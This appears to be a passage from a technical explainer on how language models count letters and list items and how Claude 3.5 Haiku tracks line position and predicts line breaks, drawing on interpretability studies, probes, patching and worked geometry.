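The gains on letter tasks were limited. In the largest pair, the model with spelling in its embeddings was more than twice as accurate at counting letters as the other, but its accuracy was still only 27.4%. It counted 3 r's in "strawberry", while the other counted 2. When asked to write words backwards, both models usually wrote them forwards.

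Spelling information also slightly improved the prediction of ordinary text. The loss, a measure of prediction error, fell from 2.912 to 2.897, an improvement that Rabe and colleagues estimate would otherwise take about 8% more computation. The benefit did not shrink when they trained a smaller pair of models on ten times as much data. Removing the rotation raised the loss only to 2.899, so for predicting text, which letters a token contains matters more than their order. That result doesn't show whether the same is true for counting.

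Counting errors remained even though the embeddings now supplied nearly everything an exact count requires. The models still had to extract the right letter from each spelling vector, add up the counts and turn the total into a number. They had under a billion parameters and relatively little training, so they may have been too weak to do this whatever their input.

Stochastic segmentation changes the training text instead of the network. StochasTok, the version by Sims and colleagues, first tokenizes the text as usual, then picks some tokens at random and replaces each with shorter tokens that spell the same string, so "berry" might become "ber" and "ry". Over many examples, models see the same word split in different ways and can learn how the spellings of the pieces relate, which would explain why the method improved their grasp of spelling.

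The gain probably depends on how much of the text is split, because splitting too many words cancelled the benefit in Kaushal and Mahowald's experiment with simple word vectors. Like Spelling Bee Embeddings, the technique gives a model better information about its tokens, but the model still has to do the counting.

### Counting words instead of letters

Counting the items in a list doesn't require knowing how they are spelled. Ait Hou and colleagues asked seven models to count the items in 1,300 lists, each 3 to 15 items long. Some lists contained common English words such as "apple" and "table". Others contained random strings of four to six consonants and digits, which took about four times as many tokens per item.

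Every model counted random strings more accurately than common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though the random strings split into more tokens. Qwen2.5-32B scored 92% on random strings and 70% on common words, while Gemma 2-27B scored 46% and 38%. Random strings are more distinctive, which may have made them easier to keep apart. The result therefore shows that extra tokens weren't the main obstacle, not that they help.

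The pattern of errors also suggests that the input isn't the cause. Qwen2.5-32B counted correctly in all 20 lists of ten common words, but in only one of 20 lists of eleven. One extra word hardly changes how the text splits into tokens, and the drop fits Qwen's tendency to turn odd numbers into even ones. Ait Hou and colleagues also used items made of several words, to check whether Qwen was counting the pieces between spaces. When the number of items was even, its answer matched that number 65–78% of the time and the number of pieces at most 12.5% of the time, so it was usually counting the right units.

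Writing out the items before giving the number removed nearly all the errors in the three models tested this way. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2-27B reached 98–100% accuracy, and OLMo 2-32B reached 97% on odd lengths and 100% on even ones. The models could therefore identify and count the items, but did so reliably only when they wrote them down first. Qwen already showed the preference for even numbers before instruction tuning, and the tuning strengthened it.

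### Ten apples, one token each

Venkatesh removed even the need to recognise where an item begins and ends. The main prompt repeats the word "apple" ten times and asks how often it appears. Venkatesh checked that each word in the list was exactly one token, so the right answer equals the number of tokens in the list. The table gives the models' answers to this prompt and its variants:

| Model | Ten apples, spaces | Ten apples, commas | Nine apples and a banana, spaces | Ten different words, spaces | Ten different words, commas |
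|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 10 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Right answer | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

Three of the five models miscounted ten apples separated by spaces, and two of those three counted correctly when commas were added. Each word was already a token, so the commas can't have helped by revealing the words. They also made Llama-3.2-1B worse at counting ten different words. No model correctly counted nine apples with a banana among them when only spaces separated the words. Ten runs of the same prompt always gave the same answer, so each cell in the table is in effect a single test. The table therefore shows that such errors happen, but not how common they are.

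Venkatesh argues that the models have the right count and that a late MLP overwrites it. Probes could recover the count almost perfectly from most layers, but a longer list also makes a longer prompt. With just 13 lists of 3 to 15 apples, a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt's length, even if the model hadn't counted anything.

The logit lens supports the overwriting account best in Llama-3.2-3B, the only one of the three models where it shows a correct answer being lost. The leading number there was the correct 10 for two layers before an MLP changed it to 14. In the other two models, the MLP replaced one wrong number with another, changing 12 to 8 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 to 8 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In all three, the wrong answer clearly takes shape near the output, as with the late suppression of letter counts.

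### Dividing the errors between spelling and counting

Zhang and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how many errors each remedy removes. If a model is wrong in a share E₀ of cases before a change and E₁ after it, the share of errors removed is

(E₀ − E₁) / E₀.

For counting in Chinese, switching from tokens to bytes reduced the error rate from 88% to 63.5%, which removed 28% of the errors. Written-out reasoning with the original tokens reduced it to 7%, removing 92%. The difference was even larger for naming the character at a given position, where bytes removed 2% of the errors and reasoning removed 95%. These errors seem to come mostly from counting and finding positions in a single run.

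Bytes helped far more with edits that don't require counting. They removed 54% of the errors when substituting characters in English and 86% when deleting characters in Chinese, where accuracy rose from 62.0% to 94.5%. Hidden spelling is therefore a major cause of failed edits. It is also the best explanation for the spelling mistakes that Wang and colleagues' small subword models made, and those mistakes almost disappeared on random strings.

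Reversing text requires a model to know the characters and keep track of which one comes next, so neither reading bytes nor reasoning is enough alone. The original model got 6% right without reasoning and 59% with it, while the byte model got 25.5% without reasoning and 93% with it.

The division is less certain for letters in English words, where tokens hide more than in Chinese. Adding the spelling to the embeddings removed only 17% of the letter-counting errors in Rabe and colleagues' largest pair, but a stronger model might make better use of the same information.

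## How does a model keep track of its position in a line?

Models get far more training in tracking their position in a line than in counting letters. Email archives, source code, chat logs, scanned articles and court rulings often break their lines near a fixed column, and a model trained on such text has to predict the newlines. But ordinary text seldom includes the number of r's in a word. Gurnee and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that grouped the skills of a language model with only 70 million parameters. Predicting newlines in fixed-width text was one of the top 400 groups.

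Gurnee and colleagues first published their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in October 2025. They chose line breaking partly because the model does it well, and they thought reliable behaviour tends to have a clearer mechanism.

The test data was varied prose with all its newlines removed, then wrapped again at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. Each new line ends at the last word boundary that keeps it within the width. Nothing in the text states the width, but by the third line Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability. Some errors are unavoidable even with a perfect character count, because whether the line should break depends on the length of the next word, which the model has to predict.

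Two lines can be enough to estimate the line width closely. The width is at least the length of a finished line, but less than that length plus a space and the next word, which didn't fit. In the Gettysburg Address wrapped at 40 characters, the first line has 34 characters and "fathers" would have brought it to 42, so the width is between 34 and 41. The second line has 40 characters and the next word, "a", would also have brought it to 42, which leaves only 40 and 41. Gurnee and colleagues didn't determine how close the model comes to this ideal inference.

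### Ten features with overlapping ranges

The researchers first used only probes and patching, but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities the model tracked. Sparse dictionary learning gave them a better starting point. They took a dictionary of 10 million features, calculated each feature's average activity at each character position in the line, and looked for features whose activity changed smoothly along the line.

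They found ten such features in the model's early layers. Each is active over a limited stretch of the line, and as one fades the next becomes stronger, so two are active at most positions. In one example, the word "called" ends 42 characters into its line, and the two features active there cover 35–55 and 45–65 characters. These ranges are approximate, since the second feature is active slightly before its range begins.

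Two overlapping features can indicate a position more precisely than either alone. Suppose one is most active at 40 characters and its neighbour at 55. If both are equally active, the count is probably near 47, and if the first is much more active, the count is closer to 40. The range of counts that activates each feature widens further along the line, so the features should distinguish 5 characters from 10 more sharply than 105 from 110. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons in mammals that are active when the animal is in a particular place. Biological perception of numbers also becomes coarser as the numbers grow.

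Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this arrangement tiling. A dictionary can represent a curve with a small group of features that are all active along its whole length. If it has more features available than the curve has dimensions, each feature can instead cover its own stretch, as seems to happen in Haiku's dictionary. A single feature then looks like an isolated detector, and researchers can't tell from it that there is a curve. Gurnee and colleagues had this problem with dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines, and understood the differences only after measuring the features on specially wrapped text.

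Bhalla and colleagues also note that several different sets of features can describe the same curve equally well, so the set a dictionary learns may depend partly on chance during training. Gurnee and colleagues checked this with dictionaries of three sizes, and all three produced features with very similar ranges. But the features can depend on more than the character count. Of three that are active between about 20 and 45 characters, one responds at every line width, another mainly in wide text, and another mainly near the end of the line.

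### A curve in six dimensions

To see the overall shape, the researchers averaged the residual stream at layer 2 over all tokens with the same line character count, which gave 150 mean vectors, one for each count from 1 to 150. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance.

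In these six dimensions, the 150 points form a continuous curve, ordered by count. The curve resembles a helix in the first three dimensions and has a more complicated twist in the other three. This curve is the counting manifold, and the count determines where a point lies on it. The ten features alone reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

The 95% figure describes averages, which leave out most of the differences between tokens. Individual tokens are scattered around the curve. When Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to pick each token's count from the 150 possible values, the typical error (root mean square) was 5 characters. The model therefore has a good but inexact estimate of its position in the line.

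Similar curves exist in open models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (T-Tech, 2026) and *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found them for line breaking, and *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) found them for other tasks.

### How a linear probe can succeed on a curve

Before finding the curve, one might have concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line, as on a ruler. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. R² is the share of the variation in the true counts that the predictions account for, so 1 would be perfect. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, their standard deviation would be about 43 characters, and the probe's typical error would be

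43 × √(1 − 0.985) ≈ 5 characters,

about the same as for the probes that choose among 150 counts.

But a linear probe measures position along one direction and ignores the others. The height of a point on a spiral staircase increases steadily with the number of steps climbed, although the staircase itself isn't straight. Even the one coordinate that the probe reads can bend considerably. Let x run from −1 at the start of the longest line to 1 at its end, and suppose that the coordinate is half a sine wave,

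z = sin(πx/2).

This coordinate rises steeply in the middle of the line and flattens out at both ends. If all values of x are equally common, the best linear prediction of x from z has

R² = (8/π²)² / (2/3) = 96/π⁴ ≈ 0.986.

The close match with the measured 0.985 is a coincidence, but it shows that an R² this high is not evidence of a straight line.

A probe can do better still with several such waves. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) study how models represent months, historical years and places. They prove that, for simple word embeddings, the coordinates of these representations are waves of increasing frequency. A linear probe can approximate the straight line f(x) = x by adding these waves in the right proportions, as in a Fourier series, and each additional wave makes the approximation more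 accurate. They observed matching shapes inside large language models, which would explain why linear probes can read dates and map coordinates from curved representations.

### Why not one dimension, or 150?

The simplest way to store a count would be as a distance along one direction, with each character adding the same amount δ. δ must be large enough for the model to distinguish 41 from 42 despite noise. But then the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and such large differences in length cause problems in a transformer.

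Rescaling makes this worse. Transformers normally bring the residual stream to a standard length before a layer reads it, so the vector's direction matters more than its length. Suppose everything else in the vector has length 1 and the count c adds a perpendicular part of length 0.05c. The count is then represented by the angle arctan(0.05c), which grows by about 0.05 radians between counts of 1 and 2, but by less than 0.001 between 149 and 150. These numbers are illustrative, but the same crowding occurs for any choice of δ, because the angle stays below π/2 radians however large the count gets.

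Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would avoid crowding, but it would take up 150 dimensions of a residual stream that has to carry a lot of other information. It would also make being off by one character as bad as being off by a hundred, because the vector for 41 would be no more similar to the vector for 42 than to the vector for 142.

Placing counts along a curve in a few dimensions gives nearby counts similar vectors while keeping distant ones easy to tell apart, and all the points can be about equally far from the origin. Dimensions beyond two give the curve more room to bend, which increases the distance between neighbouring counts.

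We can calculate the gain for a simplified case. Place 150 counts evenly around a circle of radius 1 in two dimensions. Two counts that differ by 5 are 12 degrees apart, and the distance between them is 2 sin 6° ≈ 0.21. Now use six dimensions, in three pairs. As the count goes from 1 to 150, the point circles once in the first pair of dimensions, twice in the next and three times in the last, with each circle shrunk so that the whole vector still has length 1. The distance between the same two counts becomes

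√[(4/3)(sin² 6° + sin² 12° + sin² 18°)] ≈ 0.45.

The counts are now more than twice as far apart, even though the vectors haven't become longer, so the same amount of noise will cause fewer mistakes.

Representing the count as a curve in several dimensions also lets a linear operation rotate it, whereas a linear operation on a single number can only rescale or shift it. The model uses this rotation when it compares the count with the line width.

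### Where the ripples come from

Gurnee and colleagues compared the mean vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. As expected, neighbouring counts had similar vectors. But as the counts got further apart, the similarity became negative and then positive again. The directions of the ten features and of the 150 probes showed the same pattern, which appears as ripples in a plot. The researchers call it ringing, after the way a signal oscillates following a sharp peak.

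They explain ringing as a result of fitting a sharp pattern of similarity into few dimensions. In their toy model, they arrange the counts in a circle, so that the last is next to the first, and give each a vector that is similar to those of its close neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. This is easy with 150 counts and 150 dimensions. They then look for the best approximation in five dimensions.

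Write f(d) for the desired similarity of two counts that are d steps apart. The table of all similarities has a special form, called circulant, in which each row equals the row above it shifted by one place. A Fourier transform splits any such table into waves around the circle:

f(d) = w₀ + 2w₁ cos θ + 2w₂ cos 2θ + 2w₃ cos 3θ + …, where θ = 2πd/150.

The weight wₘ measures how much the pattern depends on the wave that goes up and down m times around the circle. The constant term takes one dimension, and each wave takes two, one for a sine and one for a cosine. For a single smooth peak, the slow waves have the largest weights, so the best five-dimensional approximation keeps only w₀, w₁ and w₂.

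If the peak is very narrow, these three weights are nearly equal. Scaled so that every vector has length 1, the similarity that remains is

g(d) = (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5.

At different distances, this gives:

| Distance between counts | Desired similarity | Similarity in five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 45 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.00 |
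| 75 | 0 | 0.20 |

The peak is now much wider, and beyond it the similarity falls below zero and then rises again, as it does in Haiku. These ripples are a side effect of using fewer dimensions, which leaves out the fast waves that would have cancelled them. They don't mean that the model treats counts 75 characters apart as related.

The toy model in this derivation simplifies by treating the end of a line as joined to its beginning and by ignoring how the features' ranges widen at higher counts. Gurnee and colleagues checked how much this matters by describing the real curve with sine and cosine waves. The waves explained at most 10 percentage points less of the variance than the same number of PCA directions, which explain the most variance possible.

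Ringing also appeared in a simulation that didn't assume any waves. The researchers placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, let each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side, and made all other pairs repel each other. The points formed a rippled curve with the same alternating similarities. When they narrowed the range of attraction or added dimensions, the curve bent more strongly.

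These models show that a rippled curve is a good way to fit many distinguishable counts into few dimensions, but not that Haiku acquired it for this reason. Karkada and colleagues derive similar ripples in embeddings from the training text, where words for nearby months or years occur together more often than words for distant ones. Their proof is for words with a fixed place in a sequence, such as "April" or "1950". It doesn't carry over directly to line position, because the same word can occur anywhere in a line and the model has to compute the count each time.

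### Testing whether the model uses the curve

Probes can't show whether the network uses the curve, so Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on the network. In an ablation test, they removed the main directions of the counting manifold at one early layer and compared the effect on the loss with that of removing the same number of random directions. Removing the counting directions raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a newline. This suggests that those directions carry little other information the model needs, since losing it should have made other predictions worse too.

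The patching test changed the count instead of removing it. The prompt is a short passage about choosing a chemical element, wrapped at 50 characters. Its last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", is 42 characters long, and the expected next word, "aluminum", doesn't fit. If a is the model's internal vector at the last token and μ_c is the mean vector for a count of c, the patched vector is

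a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

This removes what is typical of a count of 42, adds what is typical of another count, and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The researchers did this for a range of counts at three neighbouring early layers. They also changed the vector at the previous word, "also", to match a count six characters lower, so that the two positions would agree.

The substitution changed whether the model broke the line, even when it was restricted to the six dimensions of the counting manifold. There is still no causal evidence of this kind for letter counting.

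The patching test used only one passage, so it is weaker evidence about line breaking in general than the ablation. The mean vectors may also contain more than the count. A count of 120 occurs only in text wrapped at 120 characters or more, so the mean vector for 120 could include information about wide lines. Still, the two tests together are strong evidence that the model relies on these six dimensions to predict line breaks.

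### From token lengths to a running count

The count starts with the token embeddings. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings for each token length from 1 to 14 characters. The averages formed a roughly circular pattern with a ripple, and three dimensions captured 70% of their variance. The first layer (layer 0) also has features for short, medium and long tokens. The model therefore has each token's approximate length from the start and needs to add up the lengths since the last newline.

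The model tracks its position in a line mainly with attention heads. Their outputs affect its representation of the character count about four times as much as MLP outputs do, so the researchers left the MLPs out of their analysis. But, as with letter counts, a head that attends equally to all the tokens in a line outputs their average length, not their total length.

The newline at the start of the line offers a way around this. In a simple construction that Gurnee and colleagues describe, a head gives every token since the newline the same small weight α and leaves the remaining weight on the newline itself, whose output is zero. After j tokens with lengths l₁, l₂, …, lⱼ, the head's output is

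(1 − αj) × 0 + α(l₁ + l₂ + … + lⱼ) = α × line character count.

With α = 0.1, a line of 40 characters gives 4.0 and a line of 39 characters gives 3.9, however many tokens they contain. The newline acts as a sink for unused attention. The method works only up to 1/α tokens, ten in this case, because beyond that the weights would add up to more than one. It also produces a straight line, which has the disadvantages described above.

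Haiku's heads also use the newline as a sink, but more roughly, with several heads dividing the line among them. Each head attends only to the newline for the first s tokens after it, then gradually shifts its attention to the line's tokens, up to the r most recent. Both s and r differ from head to head.

The amount of attention on the newline depends roughly on how far along the line the model is. If a head attends only to the newline, the line is probably still short, and the head's output indicates a count of about 4s characters, since a token averages about four characters. If no attention is left on the newline, at least s + r tokens have passed, and the output indicates about 4(s + r) characters. The head then adjusts this estimate upwards if the tokens it attends to are longer than average and downwards if they are shorter.

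Gurnee and colleagues describe a head in layer 0 that attends to the newline for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. While it attends to the newline, it strengthens the directions for counts of 5 to 20 characters and weakens those for 30 to 80. Once its attention moves off the newline, its default output indicates a count of about 40, which corresponds to eight tokens of about five characters each, including spaces. If the tokens have fewer than four characters, its output shifts towards counts of 10 to 35, and if they have five or more, it shifts towards counts above 40. When the head divides its attention between the newline and the line's tokens, it mixes the two outputs in the same proportions.

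### One line, step by step

Two lines of the Gettysburg Address show why the length correction matters. Suppose each word and its leading space form one token, and each comma is a separate token. "fathers brought forth on this continent," has 7 tokens and 40 characters, while "a new nation, conceived in Liberty, and" has 9 tokens but only 39 characters. At four characters per token, the estimates would be 28 and 36 characters, so the shorter line would seem eight characters longer.

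To follow a head through the first of these lines, take an invented head with s = 2 and r = 5. All the numbers here are illustrative, and a real head strengthens and weakens directions instead of producing a single number. Let p be the share of attention on the line's tokens. It is 0 for the first two tokens and then rises by a fifth with each further token, reaching 1 at the seventh. Let m be the average length of the tokens that the head attends to, up to the last five. The estimate is

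(1 − p) × 4s + p × (s + r) × m.

If the tokens are all of average length, m is 4 and the formula gives exactly four characters per token from the second token to the seventh. Longer or shorter tokens move the estimate up or down. For the line about the continent, the results are:

| Token | True count | Four characters per token | Attention on the newline | Average length m | Head's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
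| fathers | 7 | 4 | 100% | – | 8 |
| brought | 15 | 8 | 100% | – | 8 |
| forth | 21 | 12 | 80% | 7.0 | 16 |
| on | 24 | 16 | 60% | 6.0 | 22 |
| this | 29 | 20 | 40% | 5.8 | 28 |
| continent | 39 | 24 | 20% | 6.4 | 37 |
| , | 40 | 28 | 0% | 5.0 | 35 |

After "forth", for example, the head has 80% of its attention on the newline, which contributes 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 characters. The other 20% is on three tokens with an average length of 7, which contribute 0.2 × 7 × 7 = 9.8. The estimate is 16.2, compared with a true count of 21.

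The correction brings the estimate much closer to the truth than counting tokens does, but it also causes a mistake at the end. When the head reaches the comma, that one-character token replaces "brought" among the last five tokens. The average length falls, so the estimate drops from 37 to 35 even though the line has grown. The head also can't track progress beyond the seventh token, because it no longer attends to the newline. It would give the same estimate after 7 tokens as after 20 if the last five tokens had the same average length.

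### Combining several heads

Other heads cover the parts of the line where this one is uninformative. In Haiku, the important layer 0 heads shift their attention away from the newline at different distances, so at most positions at least one head is mid-shift and sensitive to a few more characters.

This division of labour also produces the curve. Each layer 0 head's output alone lies along what looks like a straight line. For example, one head's output might change mainly over the first 20 characters, another's between 20 and 40, and a third's after that, each in its own direction. Their sum would move in the first direction, then turn towards the second, then the third. Overlap between the ranges makes these turns gradual. A single head couldn't create such a curve from uncurved inputs, because its output is only a weighted mixture of them.

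The heads in layer 1 repeat the procedure, but in addition to the lengths of the tokens they attend to, they can also use the rough counts that layer 0 has added to the residual stream at those positions. Their individual outputs are already curved, and adding them makes the estimate more precise.

To measure the improvement, Gurnee and colleagues estimated the count from the heads' outputs alone, choosing the count whose probe responded most strongly. The five main heads of layer 0 reached an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reached 0.97. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the typical error would fall from about 11 characters to about 7.5. The linear probe's error after the same two layers is lower, at about 5 characters, but that probe reads the count differently and uses the whole residual stream, including the outputs of the MLPs and the remaining heads.

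The representation also sharpens over the next two layers. Probes trained after layers 0, 1, 2 and 3 have progressively narrower peaks and stronger ripples, as the toy model predicts for a curve that bends more.

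## How does a model decide that the next word will not fit?

The decision to end a line depends on the line character count, the line width and the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts that differ only in a number. Both wrap at 50 characters and begin with the lines "After gallium was ruled out due to melting point." and "the engineers on the project chose the chemical". The third line is "element with atomic number 50, also called" in one prompt and "element with atomic number 13, also called" in the other. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the first with "tin" but breaks the line in the second, where the next word is "aluminum".

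| Quantity | Tin | Aluminum |
|---|---|---|
| Line width (k) | 50 | 50 |
| Line character count after "called" (i) | 42 | 42 |
| Characters remaining (k − i) | 8 | 8 |
| Length of the next word with its space (j) | 4 | 9 |
| Count if the word stays on the line | 46 | 51 |

The line should break if j is greater than k − i. The two finished lines only narrow the width to between 49 and 52 characters, because the first has 49 and adding "the" would have brought it to 53. "Tin" fits at all these widths, but "aluminum" fits only at 51 or 52. A model that took the longest finished line as the width would use 49 and make the right choice in both prompts.

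To trace the decision, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt and how strongly each raises or lowers the others. On the aluminum prompt, features for the width of the previous line and the position in the current one activate features for the number of characters remaining. These combine with features for the word "aluminum" to activate features that predict a newline.

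### Where the width is

Haiku's newline tokens have their own features that respond to the number of characters between one newline and the next. These features cover overlapping ranges, as the features for the line character count do. The model seems to compute both counts in much the same way, but with partly different sets of attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the method has to change for newline tokens because it usually relies on attention to the previous newline, and the current token is also a newline.

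The width is stored only at newlines, so the model has to combine the count at "called" with the width from an earlier newline.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested this kind of storage directly in another model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt contained random strings of equal length between backticks, so the model could predict where the last string should end. In prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, they replaced the internal vectors at the closing backticks of the first two strings with vectors from prompts with strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, nearly as accurately as when it was given the shorter strings. The closing backtick therefore carries enough information to set the predicted length, as a newline appears to do for line width.

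### How an attention head compares two counts

An attention head decides how much weight to give an earlier token by computing a score. If a is the vector at the current token and b the vector at the earlier one, then, leaving out a constant factor,

score = (W_Q a) · (W_K b).

The model learns the matrices W_Q and W_K in training. The vector W_Q a is called the query, and W_K b is called the key. The score is their dot product, which is large when the two vectors point in the same direction. The head raises e to the power of each score and scales the results to sum to one, which gives the attention weights.

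Gurnee and colleagues used the attribution graph to identify what they call a boundary head, which activates the features for an approaching line end. To see what it does, they trained 150 probes for line width, as they had for the line character count, and compared the two sets of probe directions before and after applying the head's matrices.

In the residual stream, the direction for each count was most similar to the direction for the same width, but the highest cosine similarity was only about 0.25. After multiplication by the boundary head's matrices, the highest similarity was about 1, and a count of i best matched a width slightly larger than i. With the matrices of a randomly chosen head in the same layer, the count and width directions were almost unrelated.

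The boundary head therefore attends most strongly to the newline when the count is a little below the width and the line is nearly full. The researchers describe this offset as the result of twisting one curve relative to the other. Because the offset is about the same along the whole curve, the head works for any line width. It can also work with other separators, such as double newlines or vertical bars, because the comparison doesn't depend on which one the head attends to.

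### Why the curve matters

A simplified curve shows how one matrix can do this for every width at once. Take the six-dimensional curve from the comparison of counting codes, on which a point circles once, twice and three times in three pairs of dimensions as the count goes from 1 to 150. Suppose that counts and widths both follow this curve once the head has brought them into the same space. To move every count forward by ε characters, the query matrix rotates the first pair by the angle 2πε/150, the second by twice that angle and the third by three times. The score is then

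(cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ) / 3, where θ = 2π(k − i − ε)/150.

It depends only on the number of characters remaining, k − i, and has its maximum of 1 when that number equals ε.

With a one-dimensional code, the matrices could only rescale the two numbers, so the score would be proportional to their product, i × k. The table compares the two codes, with ε set to 8:

| Width | Count | Characters remaining | Product of count and width | Score on the rotated curve |
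|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42 | 8 | 2,100 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 1,000 | −0.20 |
| 100 | 92 | 8 | 9,200 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 21 | 79 | 2,100 | −0.31 |

The product is the same for a line with 8 characters left and one with 79 left. It also keeps growing along the line, so no single threshold marks the last few characters at every line width.

This argument applies only to a strictly one-dimensional code. If the head could also read a constant from each vector, it could use (−i, 1) as the query and (1, k) as the key, and their dot product would be k − i. But that already takes two dimensions, and large counts would still crowd together after rescaling, whereas the curve avoids both problems.

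On most strongly bent curves, a linear map that moves one point to the next would move other points off the curve. Gurnee and colleagues prove that a linear map can slide a curve built from sine and cosine waves along itself. The boundary heads show that this also works, at least approximately, for Haiku's curve.

The ripples in the curve also appear in the query-key products, so some widths far from the count still get a raised score. The exponential makes this mostly harmless. Suppose the head multiplies similarities by 10 and the only other token has a score of 5. At a similarity of 1, the newline gets e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + e⁵), or about 99% of the attention. At a ripple with a similarity of 0.2, it gets e²/(e² + e⁵), or about 5%.

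*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) tested for similar twisting in three open models, on bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers. Only indentation in Qwen3-4B showed strong twisting that kept the values in order. However, the paper's twist score measures how much a head changes the distances between points on a single curve. A pure rotation doesn't change those distances and would score zero, so a low score isn't evidence against the mechanism found in Haiku.

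### Several heads with different offsets

One boundary head isn't enough, because its output can be the same on either side of its peak. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a head that responds about equally to 5 and 17 characters remaining. In the simplified curve, this would happen with an offset of 11, since 5 and 17 are both 6 away from it and score 0.86. Almost any word fits in 17 characters, but only a short one fits in 5.

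A second head with a different offset resolves the ambiguity. With an offset of 5, its scores would be 1.00 for 5 characters remaining and 0.49 for 17. Haiku has sets of about three boundary heads in several layers, and the offsets are similar from set to set.

In the set that the researchers studied most closely, each head's output varies most over a different part of the range:

| Boundary head | Characters remaining where its output varies most |
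|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| Head 1 | 10–20 |
| Head 2 | 5–15 |

Each output lies almost along a straight line, but their sum forms a curve on which the numbers of characters remaining are evenly spaced. Two dimensions capture 92% of the curve's variance, while it takes six to capture 95% for the line character count. Fewer dimensions are probably enough here because only the last few dozen characters of a line matter, so the range is smaller.

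Dunefsky and colleagues first found a similar group of heads in the Llama model using prompts such as one asking for a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". Three heads in layer 18 read the requested length, one most strongly early in the sentence, one from the middle onwards and one just before the end. The same heads are involved in predicting the end of the random strings, where the model has to infer the length and counts characters instead of words. Their queries and keys also lie on matching curves with ripples. For two of the three heads, a position in the string best matched a stored length of about the same value, so the method doesn't require the small offset seen in Haiku.

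### Testing the estimate of the space left

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Haiku uses the two-dimensional curve that represents characters remaining, with the same methods as for the line character count. Removing the two dimensions made Haiku's predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline.

In the patching test, the researchers returned to the aluminum prompt and replaced the vector for the number of characters remaining with the mean vector for a different number. This changed how strongly the model predicted a newline, even though the text, and therefore the evidence for "aluminum", stayed the same.

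"Aluminum" should fit once ten characters remain on the line. It ends the sentence in this prompt, so the line needs room for a space, eight letters and a full stop. A patched value of nine would leave room for the word but push the full stop over the limit, and a full stop can't start the next line.

When the researchers patched the character count, the model still had to compare the new count with the line width. In this experiment, they replaced the result of that comparison, which is the number of characters remaining. The newline prediction changed again, as we would expect if the model uses that number to decide.

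### Comparing the space with the word

The features for an approaching line end appear about a third of the way through the model and respond the same way whatever the next word is. Later in the model, other features combine the space left with the length of the likely next word. One group, which Gurnee and colleagues call break predictors, is active only when the word is too long for the line, and it raises the score for a newline. Break suppressors are active when the word only just fits, and they lower that score. For example, a seven-letter word and its space would just fit in the eight characters after "called".

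On the aluminum prompt, a break predictor is the most influential feature in the attribution graph. It raises the score for a newline and lowers the score for "aluminum". Its two strongest inputs are a feature that promotes the word "aluminum" and one that activates as the end of the line approaches.

Some features in both groups also lower the scores of long tokens in general. This helps when the model has predicted the wrong word, because any word that comes next on the line must be short enough to fit.

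To find out how the model combines the two lengths, the researchers averaged its internal vectors about 90% of the way through the network. They took a separate average for each number of characters remaining and each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces and were only moderately curved.

If we ignore the curvature, this arrangement makes the decision very simple. Let u and v be perpendicular directions of length 1, and let r = k − i be the characters remaining. The model's vector then contains

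x = r u + j v,

and a later component can compute

(v − u) · x = j − r.

The result is 4 − 8 = −4 for "tin", which fits, and 9 − 8 = 1 for "aluminum", which doesn't. The points where the result is zero form a flat surface, with the cases that need a newline on one side and the rest on the other. (The paper gives the condition for a break as i − j ≥ 0, with i standing for the characters remaining, but this is the condition for the word to fit.)

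The directions don't have to be exactly perpendicular. If their cosine similarity is c, the result becomes (1 − c)(j − r), which has the same sign as j − r for any c below 1. But every point's distance from the dividing surface is multiplied by √(1 − c). At a similarity of 0.9, the distances would be about a third as large, and noise would cause more mistakes.

Gurnee and colleagues then used the dividing surface from these averages to classify real tokens, with an AUC of 0.91. Given a random token that comes before a newline and a random one that doesn't, the classifier gives the first a higher score 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some errors arise because the classifier uses only three dimensions, and others because Haiku doesn't always predict the right next word.

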